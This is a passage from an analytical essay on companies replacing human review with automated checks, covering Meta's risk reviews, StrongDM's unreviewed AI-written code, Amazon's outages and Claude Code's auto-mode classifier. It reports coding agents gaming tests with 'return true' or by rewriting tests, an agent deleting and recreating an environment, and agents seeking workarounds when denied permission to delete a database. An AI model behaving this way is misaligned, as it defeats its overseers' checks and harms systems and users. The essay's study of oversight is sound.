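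Uber's ATG put the second operator back within nine months, when it was running only a few cars. To reinstate audits, Sweden would have to train auditors for hundreds of thousands of companies, many of which have never had one. The government again decided against reinstatement in 2024, and a parliamentary committee did the same in March 2026, as Civilutskottet's *Associationsrätt* records. That month Företagarna called for more exemptions, estimating that companies would save SEK 1.3 billion a year if the limit rose to about ten employees. It multiplied the number of companies by an assumed audit fee of SEK 30,000 and did not subtract any losses.

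### When the owner is also the manager

In most of the Swedish companies that Riksrevisionen studied, the person in charge was also the only employee. A hairdresser who owns a salon and works there alone does not need an auditor to learn how the business is doing. The salon also has no outside shareholders to protect, so the audit mainly serves lenders, suppliers and the tax authority.

The Swedish evidence is a limited guide to whether companies drift from their owners' direction. If a hairdresser who owns a salon drops the audit and hides a tenth of the sales, the salon cheats the tax authority but still does what its owner wants. An audit protects owners more directly when some of them do not run the company, and the main Swedish results do not separate those companies from the rest. The owners of a large AI operation, unlike the hairdresser, cannot see most of the work themselves.

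The Swedish state resembles such a distant owner more closely. It relied on auditors for information about companies it could not observe, gave up much of that information to save businesses money, and promised to evaluate the results. In 2015 the Tax Agency tried to measure the effect on unpaid tax from its existing records and failed. Its staff suggested a thorough tax audit of a random sample of the exempt companies, which could have shown how much of the slower growth was real. By 2017 the state had not carried out the promised evaluation, and the agency still did not know whether the reform had affected unpaid tax.

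## Meta's automation of its product risk reviews

A US government agency had required part of the product risk review at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta itself decided to automate most of the review, whereas in Sweden the state both imposed the company audit and lifted it. Meta's review mainly protected users, who took no part in the decision.

### What the reviews were for

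Before Meta launched or changed a feature, teams of reviewers assessed whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading or toxic content. Meta called these assessments privacy and integrity reviews. Until 2025, people did almost all of this work, and no update could go out to billions of users until they had approved it, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report by Allyn and Bond (2025) for the US broadcaster NPR.

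The privacy reviews also had a legal basis. In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and agreed to run a privacy program. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had broken that agreement, for example by giving outside apps data about users' friends even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a new 20-year order, which the FTC said would end chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions.

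The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it. Meta must record the safeguards and whether the review led to approval, conditional approval or rejection. If the risk is material, it must also write a fuller statement listing any known safeguards it chose not to use and why. The order counts completely new products and anything directed at minors as material risks. Every quarter, compliance officers report on these reviews to the chief executive and an outside assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy.

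The order does not cover Meta's integrity reviews, which dealt with such things as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. It uses the word "integrity" only for protecting data from corruption or falsification.

### A questionnaire and an instant decision

In May 2025, NPR obtained internal documents about Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" that identified the risks and set requirements for dealing with them. The team itself would then verify that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new risks or those where the team wanted more feedback.

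Allyn and Bond report that the product teams would decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch products, so they have a reason not to ask. As at Uber, this sign concerns the motives of the staff, not those of the software.

The documents also show that Meta was considering automating these reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and integrity. Products and user data in the European Union were a partial exception. Decisions about them would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, where platforms face stricter rules under EU law. NPR does not report whether people would still make those decisions case by case.

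Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, had told staff about the change in March 2025, and Meta introduced it through April and May. The FTC's order names the holder of Protti's post as one of the officers responsible for the privacy program, and only a committee of independent directors can remove that person. The change therefore came from the officer in charge of the reviews, not from product managers getting around the compliance department.

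### Meta's case for the change

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people still handled novel and complex issues. It said that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. The company also told Fortune that technology made low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable (Burleigh, 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*).

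Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account more directly in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people work out in advance which decisions they can write as rules, and software then applies the rules so that nobody has to remember them. In his hypothetical example, the software would check a new product against data-deletion rules written by people, before a final human review. Any problem the software flags, or anything the rules do not cover, goes to a person. Sherman did confirm some of NPR's reporting on how the new process would work.

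The volume of work supports Meta's argument. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. A total of 25,000 a year would be about 100 every working day. Many must concern small changes that raise no new questions, and software is less likely than a tired reviewer to forget a standard requirement. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but that people must keep it in check.

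Meta could also cite the privacy program section of its regulator's order, which does not require a person to carry out the reviews and directs the company to adjust the program when more efficient technological methods appear. An outside assessor had suggested more automation as early as 2021, according to Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021). But the assessor also wanted the privacy organization to become more effective as an independent overseer, which is hard to reconcile with giving product teams more say over their own risks.

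### What the reviewers did

Current and former employees objected that the human reviewers' job had been to argue about how a change might be misused or have effects its designers had not foreseen, not just to apply rules. One current employee told NPR, "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong."

Rules written in advance work best for risks that somebody has already thought of. Sherman says that anything the rules don't cover goes to a person, but the software has to detect those cases first, and it relies on information from the product team to do so. Suppose a team builds a feature that shows users which of their contacts are nearby, and truthfully answers that it collects no new data. A human reviewer might ask whether a violent former partner could use it to find someone, but the questionnaire would cover that risk only if the people who wrote it had thought to include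 it.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers, whose teams answer the review questions, are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become so. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. He thought automation could streamline the reviews, but that their quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. The difficulty at Meta, where the checker gets its information from the builder, resembles the one Ghanem describes for AI-written software, where a checker tends to miss whatever the builder missed.

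Several of these critics were anonymous, and those still at Meta may have feared for their jobs. NPR does not identify any harmful product that the new process let through. The critics' argument is a good reason to expect automated review to miss unfamiliar risks more often, but they do not estimate how much more often.

Meta's audits of automated decisions could supply that estimate, depending on how many decisions they cover and how the auditors choose them. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 of 30,000 reviews a year, and one in every thousand automated decisions lets through a serious risk that a person would have caught. That makes 27 such decisions a year. If auditors examine a random 1% of the automated decisions, they will find one about every four years. They would find more by concentrating on the riskier projects, if they can identify them.

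Whether Meta automated only low-risk decisions depends on what it counts as low-risk. A sensitive area can contain trivial changes, such as new wording on a settings page for teenagers, so NPR's documents do not prove the company wrong. But Allyn and Bond say the automated system would approve most changes of several important kinds, including critical updates to Meta's algorithms. Under the FTC's order, any product directed at minors counts as a material risk.

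### What has happened since

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. In a memo, Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable.

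Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, an analysis on a blog for compliance professionals, says the cuts seem to have fallen on the teams responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. It also gives an innocent explanation, that Facebook grew chaotically in the early 2020s and may since have improved its processes enough to need fewer people. Either way, the cuts make the old system harder to restore, because Meta would have to hire and train reviewers again. Sweden's shortage of auditors is a much larger example of the same problem.

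By March 2026 Meta was describing AI as the core of its risk reviews. Protti writes that AI does the first pass in most cases, fills in documents, and looks for problems in product proposals and in code as engineers write it. Experts double-check its work and concentrate on new and high-impact cases. He writes that the aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

This description leaves unclear whether an expert checks every result before launch or only some of them, perhaps afterwards. If an expert checks every result before launch, Meta still requires human approval and has mainly automated the paperwork. If not, many products now launch before anyone outside the product team has looked at them. Protti says the new program produces "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no error rates and no comparison with the manual reviews.

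Better evidence may exist, because the order requires an outside assessment of the privacy program every two years. If Meta changes a safeguard during that period, the assessor must evaluate the new version for the time it was in use and separately explain the basis for that judgment. The FTC can demand the assessor's documents. An independent comparison of manual and automated privacy review would be much more informative than Meta's own statements, though it would not cover the integrity reviews.

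### How regulators responded

The first public challenge came from Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires platforms to produce "suitable and sufficient" assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. A week after NPR's report, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, and other groups sent the regulator, Ofcom, a letter titled *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025). Arturo Bejar, who once led Meta's work on integrity and care, also signed it. They asked Ofcom to declare that assessments produced wholly or mainly by automation would not normally meet the standard. They also asked whether Meta should have to assess the risks of changing its review process.

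Meta again denied that AI was making decisions about risk. Ofcom said it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions*). Ten days later, Ofcom officials said that platforms could use AI in these assessments as long as people remained accountable (Figueiredo, 2025, *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*).

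Accountability is a weaker requirement than human review, since a manager can sign an assessment that software wrote. Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) cites Ofcom's finding that two-thirds of platforms had not even named someone responsible for making sure their first assessments were robust. No platform had rated itself high-risk for suicide, self-harm or depression content. These findings are a reason to be cautious about companies' ratings of their own risks, but they cover the whole industry and do not show that automation made Meta's assessments worse.

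Two years before the automation, the US FTC tried to tighten its terms for Meta. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the FTC accused Meta of further violations, including misleading parents about their control over children's conversations in the Messenger Kids app. The FTC's proposals included limits on launching products without an independent review. Meta challenged the FTC's effort in court, and a judge paused that case in June 2025 (Foretek, 2025, *Meta Gets Court To Pause Its Challenge To FTC Privacy Order*).

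The FTC had also put its own proceedings on hold by October 2025, according to Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). In that letter, 36 groups urged the FTC to resume them, but they were objecting to the use of people's chatbot conversations to target advertising. The FTC does not appear to have publicly challenged the automation of the reviews.

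### Whose approval counts

The change may well have been a good decision for Meta's shareholders. It should speed up launches and lower costs, while users bear much of the harm if a privacy risk gets through. Fines make the company bear some of the loss. The 2019 penalty equaled about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, but it came seven years after the first settlement. A former Meta executive told NPR that, with less rigorous scrutiny, Meta was less likely to prevent harm to outsiders.

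Like Herzberg and the Swedish tax authority, Meta's users were outsiders who bore risks from a check that someone else removed. They are not Meta's principals, because they do not direct the company. Unlike Herzberg, however, they had a government agency negotiate part of the check for them, so the privacy review was partly an obligation to that agency. Meta's approval shows that the company wanted the change, but not that users accepted the added risk. Whether a company's directors may legally waive such a check is a separate question.

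Nobody knows what users would have said about the change. Some might have welcomed it, since slow reviews delay safety features as well as harmful features. The charities that wrote to Ofcom objected on behalf of children and other groups at risk, but users had not chosen those charities to represent them.

Under the FTC's order, an outside assessor and the board's independent privacy committee partly substitute for users' consent. Meta must give the committee any changes to the privacy program at least once a year. The order's section on the program does not require Meta to get the agreement of the committee, the assessor or the FTC before making a change.

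## Human code review: dropped at StrongDM, reportedly tightened at Amazon

Code reviewers look for bugs and security holes in software, whereas Meta's risk reviewers looked at what a product might do to its users. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of code changes. A team at StrongDM, which makes security software, banned human code review. Amazon reportedly made its code review stricter after a series of outages, but it denies the most widely repeated part of that story.

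### StrongDM's rules

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's internal systems. In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, set up an AI team with the engineers Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that they wrote a charter in the first hour and that its most important line was "Hands off!" Nobody was to write code by hand. The team's rules, published in February 2026, also forbid human code review. AI agents write the code, test it and revise it until it works.

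McCarthy says the charter was just a hunch at first, based on a change he had noticed in late 2024, after a new version of Claude came out. Earlier models' mistakes had piled up over a long job until the program stopped working, but the new version's code tended to become more correct as the job went on.

A founder who ran the company's technology set these rules, so the removal of human review was clearly approved. But the team was new and had no earlier results under human review to compare with, so it is hard to say what the ban changed.

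### Scenarios in place of reviewers

The team first relied on ordinary automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result. The agents soon took shortcuts. McCarthy reports that they used the single line "return true" to pass narrowly written tests. If a test checks only that an authorized employee can open a database, that line passes the test but lets everybody else in too. An agent can also rewrite tests stored with the code to match whatever the code does.

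The team then wrote what it called scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish, such as joining a company and getting access to the right folders. The team often kept the scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code could not see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data kept out of training to test whether a model has learned anything general.

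An AI model judges whether each run of a scenario went well. A fixed test would often be too rigid, because much of the team's software contains AI and can do a job acceptably in several ways. The team replaced "all tests passed" with a measure it calls satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. If agents run 200 scenarios ten times each and the judge accepts 1,960 of the 2,000 runs, satisfaction is 98%.

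Running that many trials against real services would have been impractical. The software had to work with products such as Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta, which limit how fast outsiders can send requests and may treat a flood of them as abuse. So the team had agents build working imitations of six such services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents started from each service's public documentation. Taylor then required each imitation to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to a service. The imitations let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and rehearse failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

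StrongDM says that people still decide what a system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. But because the company bans code review, nobody reads the resulting code.

### How good the substitute is

Willison, a software developer who visited the team in October 2025, was impressed by the hidden scenarios. He compared them to hiring an outside team to try to break the software, which is expensive but very effective. The three engineers had working demonstrations after only three months. But he wrote that security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

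Willison also worried about the cost. McCarthy advises that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month, has room for improvement. That money pays for both writing and testing code. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, StrongDM may have increased its spending on monitoring when it removed the human reviewers. It gained speed, since agents can test at any hour and changes don't have to wait for a colleague to read them.

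Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the more basic objection that the model judging the software may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. If so, adding scenarios will not fully remove the risk that both miss the same fault. Ghanem makes the same argument about AI-written tests and proposes measuring how much the blind spots overlap. McCarthy reports neither this overlap nor how often the judging model is wrong.

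An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose one of the 200 scenarios checks that a dismissed employee loses access, and that scenario fails in all ten runs. Satisfaction drops by only half a percentage point, although the fault might be the worst in the product. A team can guard against this by requiring certain scenarios to pass every time, but McCarthy does not mention such a rule.

Even a perfect score covers only what the scenarios test. If an agent leaves a master password in the code, a person reading the code might notice it, but a scenario would reveal it only by using that password. A reader would probably overlook a fault that appears once in 5,000 runs, but thousands of trials an hour could expose it. Because the two checks catch partly different mistakes, a company that replaces one with the other loses some protection even as it gains some.

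The hidden scenarios may also become less informative with use. If agents learn that a scenario failed and keep revising until it passes, they gain some information about it each time and can end up with software fitted to those particular scenarios. New scenarios would reduce the problem.

### Who answers for unread code

Stanford Law School also considers what happens if an access system fails because of an error that no person ever saw. The blame might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. Product liability, professional licensing and warranties were not designed for code that no person has read. A customer who asks how StrongDM tested the product could get a truthful answer about satisfaction scores and still have no standard for judging it. Software contracts still limit the seller's liability in much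 the same words as they did when engineers read every line.

Customers may find it easier to decide whom to blame than this suggests, because their contract is with the seller, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The limits on liability matter more. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or the range of scenarios tested, but says nobody has done so and insurers have no way to price it.

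The other concern in the commentary is that engineers who stop reading code will lose the skill, leaving nobody able to explain or repair a failure. AI agents can now explain and repair much of the code, so losing the skill may matter less than it once would have. It still matters if the agents investigating a failure have the same blind spot that caused it.

There is little public evidence about results. McCarthy gives no data on defect rates, security incidents or customer outcomes, and no comparison with human-reviewed software. Outsiders can inspect the work the team has released, including a system of about 32,000 lines for storing the history of AI conversations. That release is good evidence that the method can produce substantial software, but it does not show how many flaws the security products contain.

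A month after McCarthy published the rules, another security company, Delinea, completed its purchase of StrongDM. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) presents the deal as a way to control what AI agents can access. The sale does not show that unreviewed code is safe, and it is unclear whether Delinea kept the ban.

StrongDM's engineers still choose the goals and decide what counts as success, and they can change either. But without code review, a colleague can no longer stop a change because of something in the code that nobody had thought to test. If a failure occurs, the natural place to look for human responsibility is the scenarios, since a person decided what they should cover.

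### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In February and March 2026, the *Financial Times* (FT) published reports linking outages at Amazon to AI coding tools. Some of the incidents affected Amazon's online store and others its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the reports at length. Amazon responded to them with two public corrections.

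| Subject | FT | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AWS interruption in December 2025 | Lasted 13 hours, after engineers let the AI tool Kiro make changes | User error, not AI; affected one service in one of 39 regions |
| Another AWS incident linked to AI | Happened | "Entirely false" |
| Retail outages in March 2026 | A briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the causes of a trend of incidents | Only one recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
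| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Now required | No such requirement |

The December outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Four people told the FT that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. In its February correction, Amazon does not dispute the 13-hour duration or the engineers' use of Kiro. It says that someone had misconfigured the access controls and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says that no customer contacted the company about the interruption.

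These accounts differ mainly over blame. Both can be true if Kiro made a bad choice and an engineer had mistakenly given it the permissions to act on that choice. Orosz, who writes about the software industry, holds the engineer responsible for granting such broad permissions, but also points out that engineers are still learning how these agents behave.

The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which summarizes the FT's report, says that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before its changes take effect, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. If so, Kiro bypassed an existing approval requirement because of a configuration error, not because Amazon had decided to remove the requirement. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones its customers use.

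The retail outages were much more visible. On March 5, 2026, shoppers lost access to checkout, prices and their account details for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Proceed with caution'* that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector and that Amazon blamed a software deployment. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that it was one of four severe incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, told staff to attend a usually optional weekly meeting about them.

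The FT saw two versions of the document for that meeting. The earlier version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. Published reports do not establish whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid something embarrassing.

Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In its March correction, Amazon calls even that cause "unrelated to AI", saying the real fault was that its systems let one team's error spread too far. But if an engineer follows an AI tool's advice and writes the code by hand, the change is AI-assisted even though none of the code is AI-written. Amazon was also discussing outages from a single week, while the deleted reference covered several months. Its statement could therefore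 be accurate without disproving the longer trend.

### Whether Amazon tightened review

The FT attributed the sign-off rule to a briefing note by Treadwell. Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and in its correction it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* and Orosz both treat the rule as fact, but neither offers separate evidence for it.

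Better evidence supports a wider, temporary tightening. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* relays reports, based on internal documents, of a 90-day program covering about 335 of the most important retail systems, including ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to document changes before deploying them. Treadwell called the measures, which deliberately slowed the company's work, "controlled friction".

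A program like this could apply to every change in those systems, whether or not anyone used AI. Amazon could then truthfully deny having a special rule for AI-assisted work while still checking it more closely than before. This reading fits most of the published claims, but it does not explain the passage about senior engineers that the FT attributed to Treadwell's note.

Roytburg and Wharton both describe Amazon as putting people back in the loop. Neither identifies a review step that Amazon had earlier removed, so the case is weak evidence that a company regretted a removal it had approved. It is better evidence that managers will accept delay when outages become expensive. Amazon also had its own reason to act, because its store loses sales whenever customers cannot check out, whereas at Uber and Meta outsiders bore more of the harm.

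More review also requires people with time to do it. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* cites engineers who told the FT that the cuts left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon denies that the cuts caused more disruptions. Either way, a rule that sent many more changes to a limited number of senior engineers would create the kind of queue Bartolucci and Vivo describe, with pressure to approve quickly.

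In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders discouraged one source of that pressure. Their memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), tells engineers to judge work by its long-term results. It calls counts of code changes, reviews and AI usage deeply flawed, especially as targets, though it says they have so far tracked useful output fairly well. It also concedes that managers use these counts because long-term results arrive late and are hard to measure.

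### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

Three months after the retail outages, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, questioned whether human approval works well enough to rely on. In an interview with The Register, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

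Brandwine compares them to a nurse in an emergency room. On the first day, the nurse responds to every alarm. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse becomes less responsive and eventually misses a real emergency. He calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice.

The inattention of Uber's operator in Tempe fits this description. Brandwine gives no figures for how many harmful actions people or automated checks catch. His argument is most convincing for frequent approvals that nearly always deserve a yes, and less so for rare decisions that someone has time to consider, such as whether to give an agent access to a live system. Amazon could therefore follow his advice and keep the peer review it added after the Kiro incident, if that review covers granting access and not every later action.

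Brandwine proposes replacing constant approval with "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log attributes an action to an agent working on a user's behalf rather than to the user. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions for each task. If such limits had been in place and working in December, Kiro would not have acted with all of its operator's permissions.

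These limits matter because denying an agent permission once may not stop it. Brandwine describes agents that are meant to upgrade a database but fixate on deleting and rebuilding it. If they lack permission to delete it, they look for another way to get the same result. He says explaining the harm to the agent works much better than a bare refusal, but he considers none of these measures foolproof.

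Brandwine's proposal, like that of Baum and colleagues, moves control to before and after the agent acts, so a person no longer has the chance to stop a damaging action that the rules permit, such as deleting the only copy of something.

Holding someone responsible also does little good if that person cannot tell what is happening. IBM, which likewise argues for human accountability over a human checkpoint, has warned that keeping a person in the loop can be "liability laundering". The same could happen under Brandwine's plan if an engineer were responsible for dozens of agents whose work nobody had time to examine. The threat of dismissal would make that engineer more careful, but Brandwine says it does not frighten an agent.

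### Keeping the final decision

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to rely on AI reviewers from the start. She had no formal training in software engineering and ran a software project for a healthcare practice, covering tasks such as scheduling, payroll and note-taking. AI agents wrote the code, which she could not have checked line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

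She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code and ran the tests, and a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation reviewed the result. The change then went to a private trial version of the platform, where she could use it. It reached the real platform only if she approved it. The agents never had access to the production data. For difficult decisions, she could put the same question to models from several companies, which answered without seeing each other's replies.

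The operator had thus handed over the writing and most of the technical review but kept the authority to decide what went live. Ferris and Bonilla compare this with what happened after 1957, when the programming language FORTRAN let software produce machine instructions that people had written by hand. Programmers could no longer practically check every instruction, so they came to rely on test suites and mathematical proofs that the translating software was correct. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because a coding agent has to guess what its user wants and may alter its own tests.

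Her approval worked well for things she could see, such as a scheduling page not working properly in the trial version. But she had to depend on reports from software to know whether a backup was usable or a security audit had run to the end.

Several of those reports were misleading. Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report's pass rate included only the checks that returned a result. If 90 of 100 expected checks return a result and 88 pass, this method gives a pass rate of 98%, although only 88% of the expected checks are known to have passed. In the most damaging incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

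In response, the operator tested her checks by having agents deliberately recreate a known fault and confirming that the relevant check failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her accumulated checks with four outside lists of security concerns and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is encouraging for someone with no training, though it does not mean the platform was secure. The reviewing agents belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults.

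This is one project, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that its method reduced defects. Still, it shows that a final approval depends on the information the approver has. The operator could always refuse a change, but where she could not observe the result herself, her decision was only as reliable as the report she was given.

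## Claude Code's replacement of human approval with an automated check

Eric Brandwine argued, without giving figures, that people who must approve an AI agent's every action soon do it badly. Anthropic published figures on this about two months later, in August 2026, as it was changing Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code had normally waited for the user's permission before editing a file, running a command or using the network. The new default gives that decision to a classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones.

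In Anthropic's main experiment, the classifier stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Neither Uber nor Meta published such a comparison for the checks it removed. The Claude Code figures have weaknesses, but they are the strongest evidence in any of these cases that an approved removal can improve safety.

### How the check works

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions still need no check, such as reading a file or searching the code. Claude can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including most commands and any change outside the folder.

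The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, this stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reviews it, reasoning step by step. This second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, but on a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted some extra risk in return for far fewer interruptions.

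When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If no one is there to ask, it ends the session.

The classifier is not allowed to approve certain actions, even at the user's request. The built-in prohibition covers sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add other prohibitions, but Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that writing a new list can accidentally remove the built-in one. Anthropic also recommends using a fixed rule for anything that must never happen, so that the action is blocked before it reaches the classifier. A company can also keep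 human approval for chosen actions, such as publishing code, and leave the rest to auto mode.

### Who made the decision

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By November 12, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The configuration for HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, still starts in manual mode.

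Anthropic does not direct the companies that use Claude Code, so it is not their principal, but it changed the default that applies when they do nothing. Administrators can set a different default for everyone or turn auto mode off, and Anthropic promised to email administrators on its Enterprise plan before their default changed. If someone in charge read that email and let the change stand, the company agreed to remove its human approval step, but if nobody noticed, a supplier removed the step without the company's agreement.

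Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, chose to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Garner's staff had been keeping lists of permitted commands by hand. Evan Magnussen, who manages the company's engineering platform, set the classifier not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. He said it would be very dangerous to roll out such tools without records of what they do. Garner therefore dropped most advance approval but kept a way to see afterwards what its agents had done.

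Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, did not allow Claude Code to run without permission checks because of security and legal concerns. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had started building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. He abandoned it when auto mode came out. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, engineers were so tired of permission prompts that some were moving toward bypassing the checks entirely. Without auto mode's classifier, those engineers might have ended up with no check at all.

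### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in a study environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, so the experiment recorded only whether the tester would have allowed it. The classifier judged the same commands.

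The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800), and 110 got past both (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
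| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had added the classifier and kept the person, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Jensen and Meckling's careful owner would compare those six extra catches with the effort needed to get them. Suppose one session in 100 contains a dangerous command and each session produces 50 prompts. People would then have to answer about five million prompts to stop six commands that the classifier would have let through. The effort could be worthwhile if one of the six would delete a customer database, as it might. But asking for human approval only in sessions that can reach such a database would take much less effort.

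The testers were also worse at stopping the commands the classifier missed, which were the ones that most needed a second check. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands, but they caught six. These commands were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

Testers got worse at stopping dangerous commands as sessions went on, as Brandwine described. They stopped about 17% of the early ones, but only about 5% of those that followed 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

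Part of the trouble, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, is that prompts display the command rather than what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, though the script could contain anything. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving.

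### A better human check might have done better

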